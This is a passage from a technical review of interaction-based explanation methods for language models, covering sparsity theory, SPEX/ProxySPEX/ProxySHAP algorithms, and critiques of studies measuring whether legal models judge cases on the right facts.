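To measure how much this matters in practice, Chen and colleagues ran the extraction twice on the same BERT model and sentence, starting from different random γ values, and compared the 100 strongest effects of each kind. The two runs shared 10.9% of the AND effects and 16.2% of the OR effects for the smaller of two BERT models, and 17.8% and 20.9% for the larger. Two random selections of 100 sets out of 1,024 would share about 10%, so 10.9% is barely above chance.

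Most prompts have fewer than a hundred effects of each kind above the threshold, so the lower part of each list may consist of tiny effects in an arbitrary order. This can't fully explain the differences between runs, because Chen and colleagues also show a sentence for which even the five strongest effects differ. They attribute the differences to local minima, meaning solutions that no small change can improve. But every effect is a linear function of the γ values, so the total of absolute effects is convex and has no local minimum worse than the global one. The runs must differ because several solutions tie for the minimum or because the search stopped early, and running it longer would fix only the second problem.

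This affects any comparison of two lists. If a model's list changes when the prompt changes slightly, some of the change could come from the extraction. A researcher can check for this by running the extraction twice on the same scores, or avoid the problem by using only AND effects, though this makes the list longer wherever the text is redundant.

### A theorem about sparsity

Dropping the small effects is useful only if most effects are small. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give three conditions under which, they argue, a trained network has few salient AND effects. Two of the conditions concern the average gain from keeping m of the n phrases. Write ū(m) for the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets S of m phrases. The conditions are:

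- **Limited order.** No effect involves more than M phrases, where M is less than n.
- **More text helps on average.** ū(m) never falls as m grows.
- **Masking does gradual damage.** For some fixed number p, and for all m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)ᵖ · ū(m). If p is 1, half of the phrases must give at least half of the gain on average. If p is 2, they must give at least a quarter.

The theorem concerns the number of order-k effects with an absolute value of at least τ. It says that this number is at most of the order of

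n^(p+δ) · ū(1) / (τ · |η_k|).

The factor η_k measures how much the order-k effects cancel. It is their sum divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it is 1 if they are all positive and close to 0 if positive and negative effects nearly cancel. The number δ corrects the exponent. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler bound, proportional to n^ξ/τ, and reports that ξ usually lies between 1.9 and 2.2. The number of salient effects would then grow roughly with the square of the number of phrases, while the number of possible effects doubles with each additional phrase.

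The proof starts from universal matching. A random set of m phrases contains any given k phrases with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k phrases out of n. If A_k is the sum of all effects of order k, the average gain is therefore

ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A_k, summed over k from 1 to M.

The second condition makes the left side nonnegative. The third, with m′ = 1, keeps it below mᵖ · ū(1), so the average gain can grow only polynomially with the number of phrases. The first condition leaves only M unknown sums, A₁ to A_M, and the average gains for the M + 1 largest values of m determine them. The sums therefore cannot be arbitrarily large, and Ren and colleagues write the size of these sums as n^(p+δ) · ū(1).

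The final step bounds how many effects of order k can reach the threshold. By the definition of η_k, dividing |A_k| by |η_k| gives the sum of the absolute values of all effects of that order. Dividing this sum by the threshold gives the bound. For example, if the sum is 10 and the threshold is 0.5, at most 20 effects can reach the threshold.

The last step is true of any list of numbers, and it exposes a gap. The three conditions restrict only averages, where positive and negative effects can cancel. For example, suppose each of ten phrases has an effect of 1 alone, and every set of three to seven phrases has an effect of +1 or −1, with equally many of each sign at every order. The average gain from keeping m phrases is exactly m, so all three conditions hold, with M = 7 and p = 1. Yet 922 of the 1,023 nonempty sets have an effect of +1 or −1, so the list is not sparse.

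Ren and colleagues discuss near-complete cancellation as a separate case and acknowledge that their bound becomes much higher in that case. Calling the absence of cancellation a fourth condition would be clearer. It is also the hardest condition to check, because computing η_k requires all the effects of order k. Ren and colleagues write that their conditions let one know the effects are sparse without computing them, which seems too strong. The conditions also set no fixed limit on δ, so slow growth in the average gain does not by itself guarantee a small exponent.

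Cancellation is not rare either. In the film review, the three pair effects of +2.0, −0.3 and −1.0 sum to 0.7, but their absolute values sum to 3.3, so η₂ is about 0.2. Lou and colleagues find strong cancellation among the effects that one current language model has and another lacks.

### Where language breaks the conditions

Limited order is the easiest condition to accept. Ren and colleagues argue that an effect of 100 phrases would vanish if any one of them were missing, and that a network that learned such a pattern would be overfitting. But if a prompt lists ten prices and asks for their total, the correct answer may depend on all ten. The condition then fails, although a single tenth-order effect could describe the behavior.

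Redundancy violates the same condition with worse results. Ren and colleagues mention a network that recognizes the sky from any one of many blue patches, and a long document that states the same fact in ten places is redundant in the same way. The repetition produces 1,023 AND effects, up to order ten, and none of them is small. A single OR interaction replaces them all. Ren and colleagues set M to 9 in their own test with ten phrases, which is a weak condition because it excludes only the effect of all ten phrases together.

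Negation can break the second condition. For "never", "fails" and "impress", keeping one word changes BERT's score by −0.39 on average, keeping two changes it by −0.93, and keeping all three changes it by +0.96. The score falls as words are added, until the last one raises it. The same could happen in any passage that argues against a view before supporting it.

Ren and colleagues checked this condition on 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs with questions. They gave three models the first 30 or so words of each paragraph and scored the next word. The average gain never fell in 84.5% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. They had first discarded passages where the ten chosen words added little to the score or where the model predicted a word like "the". The first filter selects prompts where keeping all ten words helps, which makes the condition easier to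 meet, so the share would probably be lower on an unfiltered sample.

Relevant passages in a long text violate the third condition only when the answer needs at least two of them. If one sentence out of 100 contains the answer, a random half of the sentences includes it half of the time, so p = 1 is enough. If the answer needs two articles, as in the question about the film director's birthplace, keeping only one doesn't raise the output. ū(1) is then zero while ū(2) is not, so no value of p satisfies the inequality, even though the model has exactly one interaction effect. The conditions are therefore at best sufficient for sparsity, since some of the sparsest prompts violate them.

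On a parity task, the bound is too loose to exclude anything. Ren and colleagues trained a small network to determine whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. It got all 1,000 training sequences right, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7. With p near 10 and n = 10, the bound is in the billions, although the prompt has only 1,024 subsets. On the SQuAD passages, p was only about 0.9 to 1.5. Text tasks rarely involve parity, but a puzzle about a coin that several people may or may not turn over does.

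The theorem covers AND effects. Both Chen and colleagues and Ren, Zhang and colleagues extend it to OR effects by swapping masked and kept phrases. The extension works only if the swapped score also meets the theorem's conditions. The third condition then requires that masking a few phrases lower the score by a fair share of the total. Redundant texts don't meet this condition, because masking one of ten repetitions doesn't change the score, even though OR effects are sparsest in such texts.

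### How short the lists are

The measurements are more convincing than the theorem. Ren and colleagues counted the salient AND effects, out of 1,024 possible ones, in the SQuAD passages, using a threshold of 5% of the largest effect and a noise allowance of 4%. The table gives averages per passage.

| Model | Salient effects where more text always helps on average | Salient effects in the other passages | Upper bound from the theorem |
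|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The bound holds on average but is about six times too high. The passages that violate the second condition have longer lists, though these are still short compared with 1,024. So the condition seems to be related to list length without being necessary for a short list. List length also varies widely between passages. For OPT-1.3B, the mean is 29 salient effects and the standard deviation is 52, so a few passages must have far more than 29.

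These are small models from 2022 and 2023. Lou and colleagues extracted AND and OR effects from newer ones, including Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, and usually found 50 to 150 per prompt. With ten words per prompt, that is 2% to 7% of the 2,048 possible effects. The range is rough because they used only 20 prompts from a collection of financial texts and 20 from a collection of Wikipedia articles.

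A good way to test the short list is to predict the masked scores from it alone. This is better than counting the effects above a threshold, because 900 small dropped effects can add up to a large one. Qin and colleagues ran this test on multiple-choice questions and found that predictions from the strongest 3% or 5% of the effects closely matched the scores. For ten phrases, that would mean predicting 1,024 scores from about 61 or 102 effects.

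That is evidence about the models, because universal matching guarantees a good fit only for the full set of effects. 61 effects could not come close to reproducing 1,024 random scores, even with a free choice between AND and OR, so a language model's scores must have a good deal of structure. Some of that structure may be unremarkable, since a model that only added up ten word scores would also have a very short list.

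Most of these studies select about ten meaningful words and leave the others in place as background. Chen and colleagues also tested BERT on sentences of 15 tokens with every token treated as a phrase, which takes 32,768 masked prompts per sentence. The salient effects still fit the scores well. With about 20 phrases, Kang and colleagues needed a few thousand AND effects out of about a million possible sets. That is extremely sparse and makes computation much easier, but the list is too long for anyone to read.

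If the number of salient effects grows like n^1.9 to n^2.2, a prompt of 1,000 phrases would have between half a million and four million of them, ignoring constant factors. "Sparse" means that salient effects are a tiny share of all possible effects, so a long prompt can still have an enormous number of them.

The lists are also short partly by design. The extraction method sets the γ values to shrink the effects and uses the noise allowance to shrink them further. In the legal study, it also starts from baseline values that researchers trained for sparsity. A short, accurate description is still useful, but a figure such as "50 to 150 interactions" measures how briefly one can describe the model's scores on masked versions of a prompt, not how many patterns the model stores.

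### Using a second model to choose the list

If many short lists fit one model equally well, choosing among them requires another criterion. Chen and colleagues propose preferring effects that also appear in other models trained for the same task. They reason that a pattern found in only one model is more likely to be an accident of its training.

The method extracts effects from several models at once, each with its own γ values. For every set of phrases, it takes the largest absolute effect across the models, then minimizes the sum of these maxima. Suppose two models each need an effect of size 2. The sum is 2 if both have it on the words "black" and "dog", but 4 if one has it on "black" and "dog" and the other on "they" and "said". The method therefore favors descriptions in which the models have effects on the same sets of phrases.

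Any effect smaller than the maximum for its set adds nothing to the sum, so a model could have many redundant small effects without increasing it. To penalize these effects too, Chen and colleagues add the total of all absolute effects, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. A larger weight made the models' lists overlap less and hardly changed their sparsity. Chen and colleagues also build each model's γ values from a common part and a limited individual correction, assuming that well-trained models divide their scores between AND and OR in similar ways.

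For one film-review sentence, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 strongest effects under this method, compared with 16 when each extraction was optimized only for sparsity. The method works as intended, but because it rewards overlap, the overlap is weak evidence that the two models work alike. Universal matching doesn't strengthen that evidence, because it holds for any choice of γ.

Preferring shared effects makes sense for a study of what models in general learn about language, but it could be harmful in an audit of one model. SaulLM may be the only model that uses "with a shovel" to judge the wrong man's assault, and an auditor would want to see that. A joint extraction can't delete the phrase's influence, since the effects must still reproduce SaulLM's scores, but it might express that influence through sets that a second model happens to use. Lou and colleagues extract the effects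 from each model separately and compare the lists afterwards, so their procedure doesn't reward the overlap they report.

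## Finding interactions in long prompts

To compute every interaction effect exactly, a researcher has to run the model on all 2ⁿ masked prompts and then do about n·2ⁿ additions and subtractions. The runs take most of the time. In the legal study, the 1,024 runs for ten phrases took 4 to 15 minutes. At that speed, the roughly one million runs for twenty phrases would take 3 to 11 days, and the runs for thirty phrases would take 8 to 30 years.

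Searching only for low-order effects still leaves too many candidates in a long prompt. A prompt with 1,000 phrases has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, and a method like Faith-Shap has to fit a number for each. A method for long prompts must find the few large effects without listing all the candidates.

Studying fewer phrases takes less computation. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) recommends a small set of salient inputs when the goal is to track how interactions change during training. In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a stand-in model to select part of a long text, then run the target model on masked versions of that part. They score single features, but the same filter could precede a search for interactions. However, a filter based on single-phrase scores may discard phrases that matter only in combination.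 In the invented scores for the film review, "fails" has a Banzhaf value of −0.05, so a filter would probably drop it and miss the +2.0 effect of "never" and "fails".

### The sparse Möbius transform

Kang and colleagues (2024) assume that only K effects differ from zero, where K is far smaller than 2ⁿ. Their *sparse Möbius transform* keeps some phrases in every masked prompt. By the definition of interaction effects, the measured effect of any group of other phrases then also includes every effect that group shares with the kept phrases. A few runs therefore give sums of many effects, and the method tries to arrange these sums so that most contain only one large effect.

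Suppose the six-word review has just four nonzero effects: −1.0 for "fails", +1.2 for "impress", +2.0 for "never" and "fails" together, and +1.8 for "never", "fails" and "impress" together. Someone who doesn't know these effects can find them as follows.

1. Pick two words, "never" and "fails", and keep the other four throughout. Run the model on the four possible prompts and apply the alternating sum. This sorts all the effects into four bins and gives the total of each.

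| Effects in the bin | Total | What the total contains |
|---|---|---|
| Those with neither word | +1.2 | impress |
| Those with only "never" | 0 | nothing |
| Those with only "fails" | −1.0 | fails |
| Those with both words | +3.8 | +2.0 for the pair and +1.8 for the trio |

2. Repeat the four runs with one extra word masked, for each of the six words in turn. Masking a word removes every effect that involves it. If a bin holds a single effect, its total either stays the same or drops to zero, and the words that bring it to zero are the members of the set. The +1.2 disappears only when "impress" does, so it belongs to "impress" alone. The +3.8 drops to +2.0 without "impress", so that bin must hold more than one effect.

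3. Start again with two other words, "to" and "impress". The bin with neither word now totals −1.0 + 2.0 = +1.0, and the bin with only "impress" totals 1.2 + 1.8 = +3.0. Both are mixtures, but the −1.0 and the +1.2 are already known. Subtracting them leaves +2.0 and +1.8, each alone in its bin, and the test in step 2 identifies the sets.

This takes 2 × 4 × 7 = 56 runs, compared with 64 for the exact method. The difference is small for six words, but the number of runs grows only in proportion to K·n. In simulations with 100 effects among 1,000 inputs, Kang and colleagues recovered all the effects with roughly 100,000 runs, whereas the exact method would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

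Step 2 takes fewer runs if no effect involves more than t phrases. The researcher can then mask large groups of phrases, instead of one extra phrase at a time, and work out the members of the set from the pattern of results. This is *group testing*, which Robert Dorfman described in 1943 as a way to find syphilis among soldiers by pooling their blood samples. The number of runs then grows like K·t·log n. The bins also have to change. A pair chosen from 1,000 phrases would almost never include any of the handful picked in step 1, so nearly every effect would land in the same bin. To avoid this, the method switches whole groups of phrases on and off.

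The K·n guarantee assumes that the nonzero effects are drawn at random from all possible sets of phrases. With 1,000 phrases, a typical effect would then involve about 500 of them, which is unrealistic for language. The low-order version is more plausible, but it still assumes that effects are distributed at random, while real ones share words, as "never fails" and "never fails to impress" do. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a better algorithm could use the overlap.

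Small effects cause more trouble, because a real model has many of them where the theory assumes zeros. The 2024 proof allows for noise, but it adds noise to the bin totals rather than to the model's scores, so it leaves out how the alternating sum amplifies noise. The tests with up to 1,000 inputs used artificial functions, and the tests on BERT used about 20 phrases. When Kang and colleagues introduced SPEX a year later, they reported that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because of amplified noise.

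### SPEX

SPEX keeps the bins and the subtraction, but searches for large Fourier coefficients instead of large interaction effects, because computing Fourier coefficients doesn't amplify noise. It then converts the coefficients into interaction effects.

SPEX begins by drawing eight random groups, each with about half of the phrases. Switching a group on flips each of its phrases from kept to masked or from masked to kept. The eight groups can be switched on or off in 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and SPEX runs the model once for each. A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 bin totals. The bin that contains the coefficient of a set T depends on whether T shares an odd or an even number of phrases with each group. Because the groups are random, the large coefficients spread across the bins.

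To find out which set a bin contains, SPEX flips some further phrases in all 256 prompts. This reverses the sign of T's coefficient if T includes an odd number of those phrases, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If one coefficient dominates a bin, the bin's total therefore stays about the same size, while its sign depends on T. After several different flips, the sequence of signs identifies T. The small coefficients in the bin add noise, which makes some of the signs wrong.

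Error-correcting codes solve this problem in digital communication, and SPEX takes its flips from a common one, the BCH code. The basic decoder finds T as long as the number of phrases in T plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues set t to 5, arguing that important sets are rarely larger. The decoder can then find a pair despite three wrong signs, but it can find a set of five only if every sign is correct. SPEX also retries with the least certain signs reversed, which corrects more errors, but the largest set it can find still has roughly t phrases.

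SPEX repeats this procedure with three independent draws of the groups, so that sets which collide in one draw may separate in another. For 1,000 phrases, the total is 43,008 runs. For 8 to 11 phrases, the nominal total is 16,128, far more than the 2,048 at most that exact calculation needs. Exact calculation takes fewer runs for up to 14 phrases.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 examples from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a paragraph. The phrases were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two. DistilBERT, a small BERT variant, scored the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B answered the questions. The table gives R² on 10,000 random masked prompts per example, averaged over examples of similar length.

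| Task | Number of phrases | SPEX | Best single-phrase method | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

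For the longest inputs in each data set, the R² of SPEX is 15% to 20% higher than that of the best single-phrase method. On inputs short enough for interaction indices to finish computing, SPEX is about as accurate as the best of them, and on HotpotQA sometimes a little worse, so its main advantage is that it keeps working on long inputs. Its accuracy falls with length, and an R² of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variance unexplained. The researchers masked phrases with the token for unknown words, a method that Basu and Chakraborty found unreliable on GPT-2, so some of the variation in Llama's scores may come from the mask.

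In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences necessary to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions for each question, calculated the share of marked sentences in each, and averaged the shares. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and the closely related Faith-Banzhaf at every number of runs they tried. But a single marked sentence also gets a full score, so a high average shows that SPEX found relevant sentences but not that Llama combined them. One example with 128 sentences is more convincing, because its strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences the annotators had marked.

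SPEX fails when too many coefficients are large, because most of them then share a bin with others. A model could give each of 1,000 words a fixed weight, all of similar size, and add them up. It would have no interactions, and an ordinary linear regression would fit its scores perfectly. But 1,000 coefficients in 256 bins average about four per bin, and only about 20 would have a bin to themselves. SPEX would find little to subtract and would probably stall. For the longest reviews, SPEX found 82 coefficients on average, fewer than one for every ten words. Most words may have had almost no effect, or SPEX may have missed many small effects.

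### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of interactions

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for DistilBERT but not for a large model. Butler and colleagues reduce the number by training a faster substitute. Their method, ProxySPEX, runs the model on a few thousand random masked prompts, then fits *gradient-boosted trees* to the scores. A decision tree predicts a score by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, here about whether the prompt contains a certain phrase. Boosting adds hundreds or thousands of trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones.

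ProxySPEX calculates interactions from the structure of its trees. Suppose a tree first checks whether the prompt contains "fails". If it doesn't, the tree predicts +1. If it does, the tree checks for "never", and predicts −1 without it and +1 with it. ProxySPEX starts at the last check and works upward. At each check, it combines the coefficients of the two branches. Half their sum goes to sets without the phrase being checked, and half their difference goes to sets with it. This tree has Fourier coefficients of 0.5 for the empty set, for "fails" and for the pair, and −0.5 for "never". Converted into interaction effects, they are −2 for "fails", 0 for "never" and +2 for the pair, so adding "never" cancels the effect of "fails". For the full collection of trees, about 200 coefficients predicted the scores of reviews and captioned images just as well as a much longer list did.

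The fitting algorithm builds a tree one question at a time, choosing each for how much it improves the tree's predictions. It finds a set of three phrases more easily if some of them also matter alone or in pairs. ProxySPEX therefore depends on *hierarchy*, the assumption that a set with a large coefficient has subsets with large coefficients.

To check this, Butler and colleagues took 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, and ran SPEX until it reached an R² above 0.9. For each set of phrases with one of the strongest coefficients, they counted how many of its *direct subsets*, which leave out just one phrase, also had one of the strongest coefficients. On average, more than 80% did.

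Single phrases inflate that number. The only direct subset of a single phrase is the empty set, which is nearly always on the list, so single phrases nearly always score 100%. A list with the empty set, 79 single phrases and 20 pairs made up of other phrases would reach 80%, even though none of its pairs had a direct subset on the list. Better evidence of hierarchy comes from a stricter count, which found that nearly every set on the lists can be built from the empty set by adding its phrases one at a time, in some order, with every intermediate set also on the list.

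Even so, the finding is about Fourier coefficients, and in that basis a single AND interaction spreads evenly over all the subsets of its phrases. It would therefore count as perfectly hierarchical even though no smaller set has an effect. The result justifies using trees, but it doesn't show that a large set of phrases with an interaction effect contains smaller sets that also have one. It also comes from DistilBERT and CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, neither of which generates text.

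Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with the LASSO, a linear regression that sets most weights to zero. They used 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 examples each from the question-answering datasets HotpotQA and DROP, and 50 captioned images. For HotpotQA and DROP, they used Llama models with 8 billion parameters according to the main text, but the 3-billion-parameter one according to the appendix. With the same number of runs, ProxySPEX predicted the scores of new masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than the LASSO. As the number of runs increased, ProxySPEX kept improving after the LASSO had stopped.

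On the reviews and images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth as many model runs. It was only about three times faster on DistilBERT and five times faster on CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The speedup should be larger for a model that is slow to run.

Trees do badly when the hierarchy is missing. Butler and colleagues built artificial functions from ten random sets of exactly five inputs, with a Fourier coefficient for each set and none for its subsets, and the trees predicted them poorly. Each such coefficient is a parity. Knowing whether one of the five inputs is present doesn't help to predict a parity, so a tree gains no accuracy by splitting on any one of them. A prompt like the coin puzzle could cause the same problem. An AND interaction among many phrases is less of a problem because it also produces Fourier coefficients for its subsets. With ten phrases, though,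 those coefficients are small, since only one random masked prompt in 1,024 keeps all ten.

### Correcting the substitute

Interactions calculated from the trees describe the trees and may differ from the model's. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) address this in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* with ProxySHAP, which estimates averaged scores such as the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. These indices are linear, so the index for the model equals the index for the trees plus the index for the difference between the model's and the trees' outputs. ProxySHAP calculates the first term exactly, estimates the second from the trees' errors on the sampled prompts, and adds the two.

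The exact part is also faster than in ProxySPEX. A tree with d questions on a path can have up to 4ᵈ Fourier coefficients, so ProxySPEX becomes much slower on deep trees. ProxySHAP goes through the tree's end points instead. Suppose an end point predicts c for prompts that contain all the phrases in R and none of those in L. It contributes to the interaction effect of every set that combines R with any selection of phrases from L. The contribution is c if the selection has an even number of phrases and −c if it has an odd number. In the small tree above, this gives −1 − 1 = −2 for "fails" and 1 + 1 = +2 for the pair, as before. Weighted sums of these contributions give the indices.

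The correction removes the trees' bias but adds random error. For the Shapley interaction index of k phrases, with k at least 2, the variance can grow like n^(k−1)/m, where n is the number of phrases in the prompt and m is the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 inputs, or when m is much larger than n^(k−1). For sets of three among 1,000 phrases, the second condition requires far more than a million runs, so on long prompts the user has to rely on the trees' uncorrected estimates.

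Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ, often by a factor of ten or more. It also did better than ProxySPEX on 200 captioned images with two versions of CLIP. On those images, the correction made the computation take about ten times as long without improving the result.

However, these tests provide little evidence about long prompts, and it is still unknown how well ProxySHAP works on a language model reading a thousand words. The only purely textual data set consists of film reviews cut to 14 words and scored by DistilBERT. Three data sets have more than 1,000 inputs, but all three are tables, and the models ProxySHAP explains for them are boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that this may favor a substitute made of trees and point to their results on other kinds of model, but those models have at most about 90 inputs.

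### What random masks leave out

The R² values for SPEX and ProxySPEX come from random masked prompts that keep each phrase with probability 1/2. If a prompt has 1,000 words and each is masked separately, about 95% of the masked prompts keep between 469 and 531 words, and practically none keep more than 600. The test therefore measures how well an explanation predicts the model's scores on texts missing about half their words, and the full prompt, which the user wanted explained, has almost no effect on the result.

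An explanation can do almost perfectly on this test and still be wrong about the full prompt. Suppose four phrases each add 1 to the score, and ten others together add 1 only when all ten are present, as might happen with ten prices that the model has to total. The full prompt scores 5. An explanation that misses the ten-phrase effect predicts 4, but its R² is still 0.999 because the effect appears in so few of the test prompts.

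The test can also be too harsh. Shapley values had an R² of −17.31 on the longest film reviews, but the usual way of estimating them gives the most weight to prompts with almost everything or almost nothing masked. The poor result is a good reason not to use them to predict the model's output on half-masked reviews, but few people want to use them for that.

Kang et al. and Butler et al. also ran a test that starts from the full prompt. They used each explanation to choose the phrases whose removal should change the score most, then masked those phrases and measured the change. Masking the phrases chosen with ProxySPEX changed the score more than masking those chosen with the LASSO on all four data sets. SPEX, given the same number of runs, beat the LASSO only on film reviews. The test covers inputs close to the full prompt, but it measures how well an explanation identifies important phrases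 and doesn't check whether it groups them correctly.

Rewriting the prompt is a more direct check, as with the synonyms that fixed GPT-4o mini's answer to the altered trolley problem. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B answered the same puzzle correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX attributed much of the error to the closing remark that the reader hasn't stretched yet, including a joint effect of "you", "haven't" and "yet". This is surprising because the remark is a reason *not* to pull the lever and should make the right answer easier. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. The sentence had misled the model, as SPEX indicated, but most of the errors remained without it.

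## What has been measured in language models

In four studies, researchers have used short lists of AND and OR interactions to examine whether a model judges a legal case on the right facts, how stable its interactions are when the format of a question changes, whether different models share interactions, and how fine-tuning affects them. Three of the studies found that interactions among a few phrases are more stable or more widely shared than those among many phrases. The study of legal judgments didn't test this, but found that positive and negative effects largely cancel. All four studies use the same method and their authors largely overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

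### Legal judgments

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that name the correct offense do so for the right reasons. The paper is the final version of *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to write out its reasoning, SaulLM for English law and BAI-Law for Chinese law. They drew 100 cases from each of two English and three Chinese collections.

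Two senior lawyers chose ten phrases per case. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then labeled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden, and each phrase got the majority's label. In the case where Andy bites Charlie and Bob kills Charlie with a shovel, the relevant phrases for Andy are "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured". "Morning" and "had an argument" are irrelevant, and the four phrases about Bob are forbidden. The annotators mostly agreed. All 16 labeled "with a shovel" as forbidden, and 13 did the same for "hit".

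An AND interaction counts as reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase. Otherwise its whole effect counts as unreliable. An OR interaction counts proportionally, so if two of its three phrases are relevant, two-thirds of its effect is reliable. If R(S) is the reliable part of the effect I(S), then

reliable share = Σ |R(S)| / Σ |I(S)|, summed over all salient AND and OR interactions.

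In the assault case, the reliable share was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law, although both models predicted the right offense. SaulLM's reliable effects included +0.47 for "slightly injured" and +0.33 for "bit". Among the phrases about Bob, "with a shovel" had an effect of +0.93, "injuring" +0.19 and "death" −1.04. Chen and colleagues conclude from the full set of cases that more than half of the interactions are unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment.

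The formula ignores signs, so the effects of "with a shovel" and "death" add 1.97 to the unreliable strength, although together they change the score by only −0.11. The 41.5% is therefore not the part of the score that comes from the right facts.

The share also depends on how many phrases have each label. The next table gives the percentage of all possible AND sets that count as reliable in the assault case and in the case where two men rob Andy. These percentages are roughly the shares a model would have if its effects fell on sets of phrases at random.

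| Phrases in the set | Assault: 4 relevant, 2 irrelevant, 4 forbidden | Robbery: 3 relevant, 7 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 31% | 53% |
| 3 | 17% | 71% |
| Any number | 6% | 88% |

In the assault case, a large set almost always includes a forbidden phrase. The robbery case has no forbidden phrases, so a large set almost always counts as reliable. SaulLM's 41.5% is about what random effects of single phrases would give, which supports the criticism of the model. But its reliable share of 81.4% in the robbery case is not evidence that it handled robbery better. An average over many cases also depends on how many forbidden phrases they contain.

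Another problem is that the formula covers only salient interactions. In a case about a fistfight, the 50 strongest of SaulLM's 2,048 effects had an average absolute size of 0.078, and the other 1,998 averaged 0.005. The absolute sizes of the 50 strongest therefore add up to about 3.9, and those of the rest to about 10. Most of the small effects may cancel out in the score, but that is not a good reason to leave them out of a measure that ignores signs.

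### The judge, the volunteer and the programmer

The occupation test shows a more basic weakness of the reliable share, which did not detect the bias that the test was meant to find. When the robbery victim was a judge, SaulLM answered "Robbery", and its reliable share was 81.4%. When the victim was a volunteer, it answered "Not mentioned", and the share rose to 84.0%.

This is because the annotators labeled the occupation irrelevant, not forbidden. Its joint effect with "a day's work" and "belongings" therefore counts as reliable, since "belongings" is relevant. But an interaction through which the victim's job affects the verdict should count against the model.

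For the judge, this joint effect was 0.22, and the effect of the occupation alone was 0.19. For the volunteer, the joint effect fell to 0.06. Chen and colleagues call interactions with the occupation important factors in the changed answer. But for a programmer the two effects were 0.22 and 0.20, as large as for the judge, and SaulLM still answered "Not mentioned". These are effects only on the score of "Robbery", while the answer also depends on the scores of the other possible answers. To explain the change, one would also have to compute the effects on the score of "Not mentioned".

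It therefore remains uncertain whether the interactions identify the cause of the bias.

### Cancellation, and the claim about long reasoning

Chen and colleagues also measured how far positive and negative effects cancel:

cancellation = 1 − (|sum of AND effects| + |sum of OR effects|) / (sum of all absolute effects).

The result is 0 if all the AND effects have the same sign and so do all the OR effects. It is 1 if the AND effects sum to zero and so do the OR effects.

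| Collection | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek's Qwen | Legal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 (Chinese) | 78% | 82% | 63% (BAI-Law) |
| LeCaRD (Chinese) | 79% | 66% | 85% (BAI-Law) |
| LEVEN (Chinese) | 78% | 78% | 84% (BAI-Law) |
| LegalBench (English) | 75% | 83% | 77% (SaulLM) |
| LexGLUE (English) | 98% | 96% | 30% (SaulLM) |

Cancellation exceeds 60% in 14 of the 15 combinations. Chen and colleagues consider canceling interactions often to be unreliable noise, and write that more reliable large models typically have less cancellation. The table gives little support for this link between reliability and cancellation, because SaulLM has the least cancellation on one English collection but an ordinary amount on the other.

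Cancellation does not imply noise either. In the invented scores for the film review, the effects sum to 2.1 and their absolute values to 7.9, so 73% cancels even though none of the effects are noise. "Fails" has a negative effect because it is usually a criticism, and "never fails" has a positive one because the two words together are praise. Any text containing "but" or "not" should produce some cancellation.

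Chen and colleagues found that most of the interaction strength was in low orders. They write that this challenges the assumption that language models can do long-chain reasoning, and they compare the models to a bag of words, a method that counts words and ignores their order.

The experiment can't support this. The prompt includes an instruction to name the charge in one word and ends with "The specific charge is", and v is the log-odds of a fixed answer at that point. No model could write out any reasoning first, including the one DeepSeek had trained to do so. The experiment measured how models of 7 to 14 billion parameters score an immediate answer, which is little evidence of what they, or much larger models, can work out over several pages.

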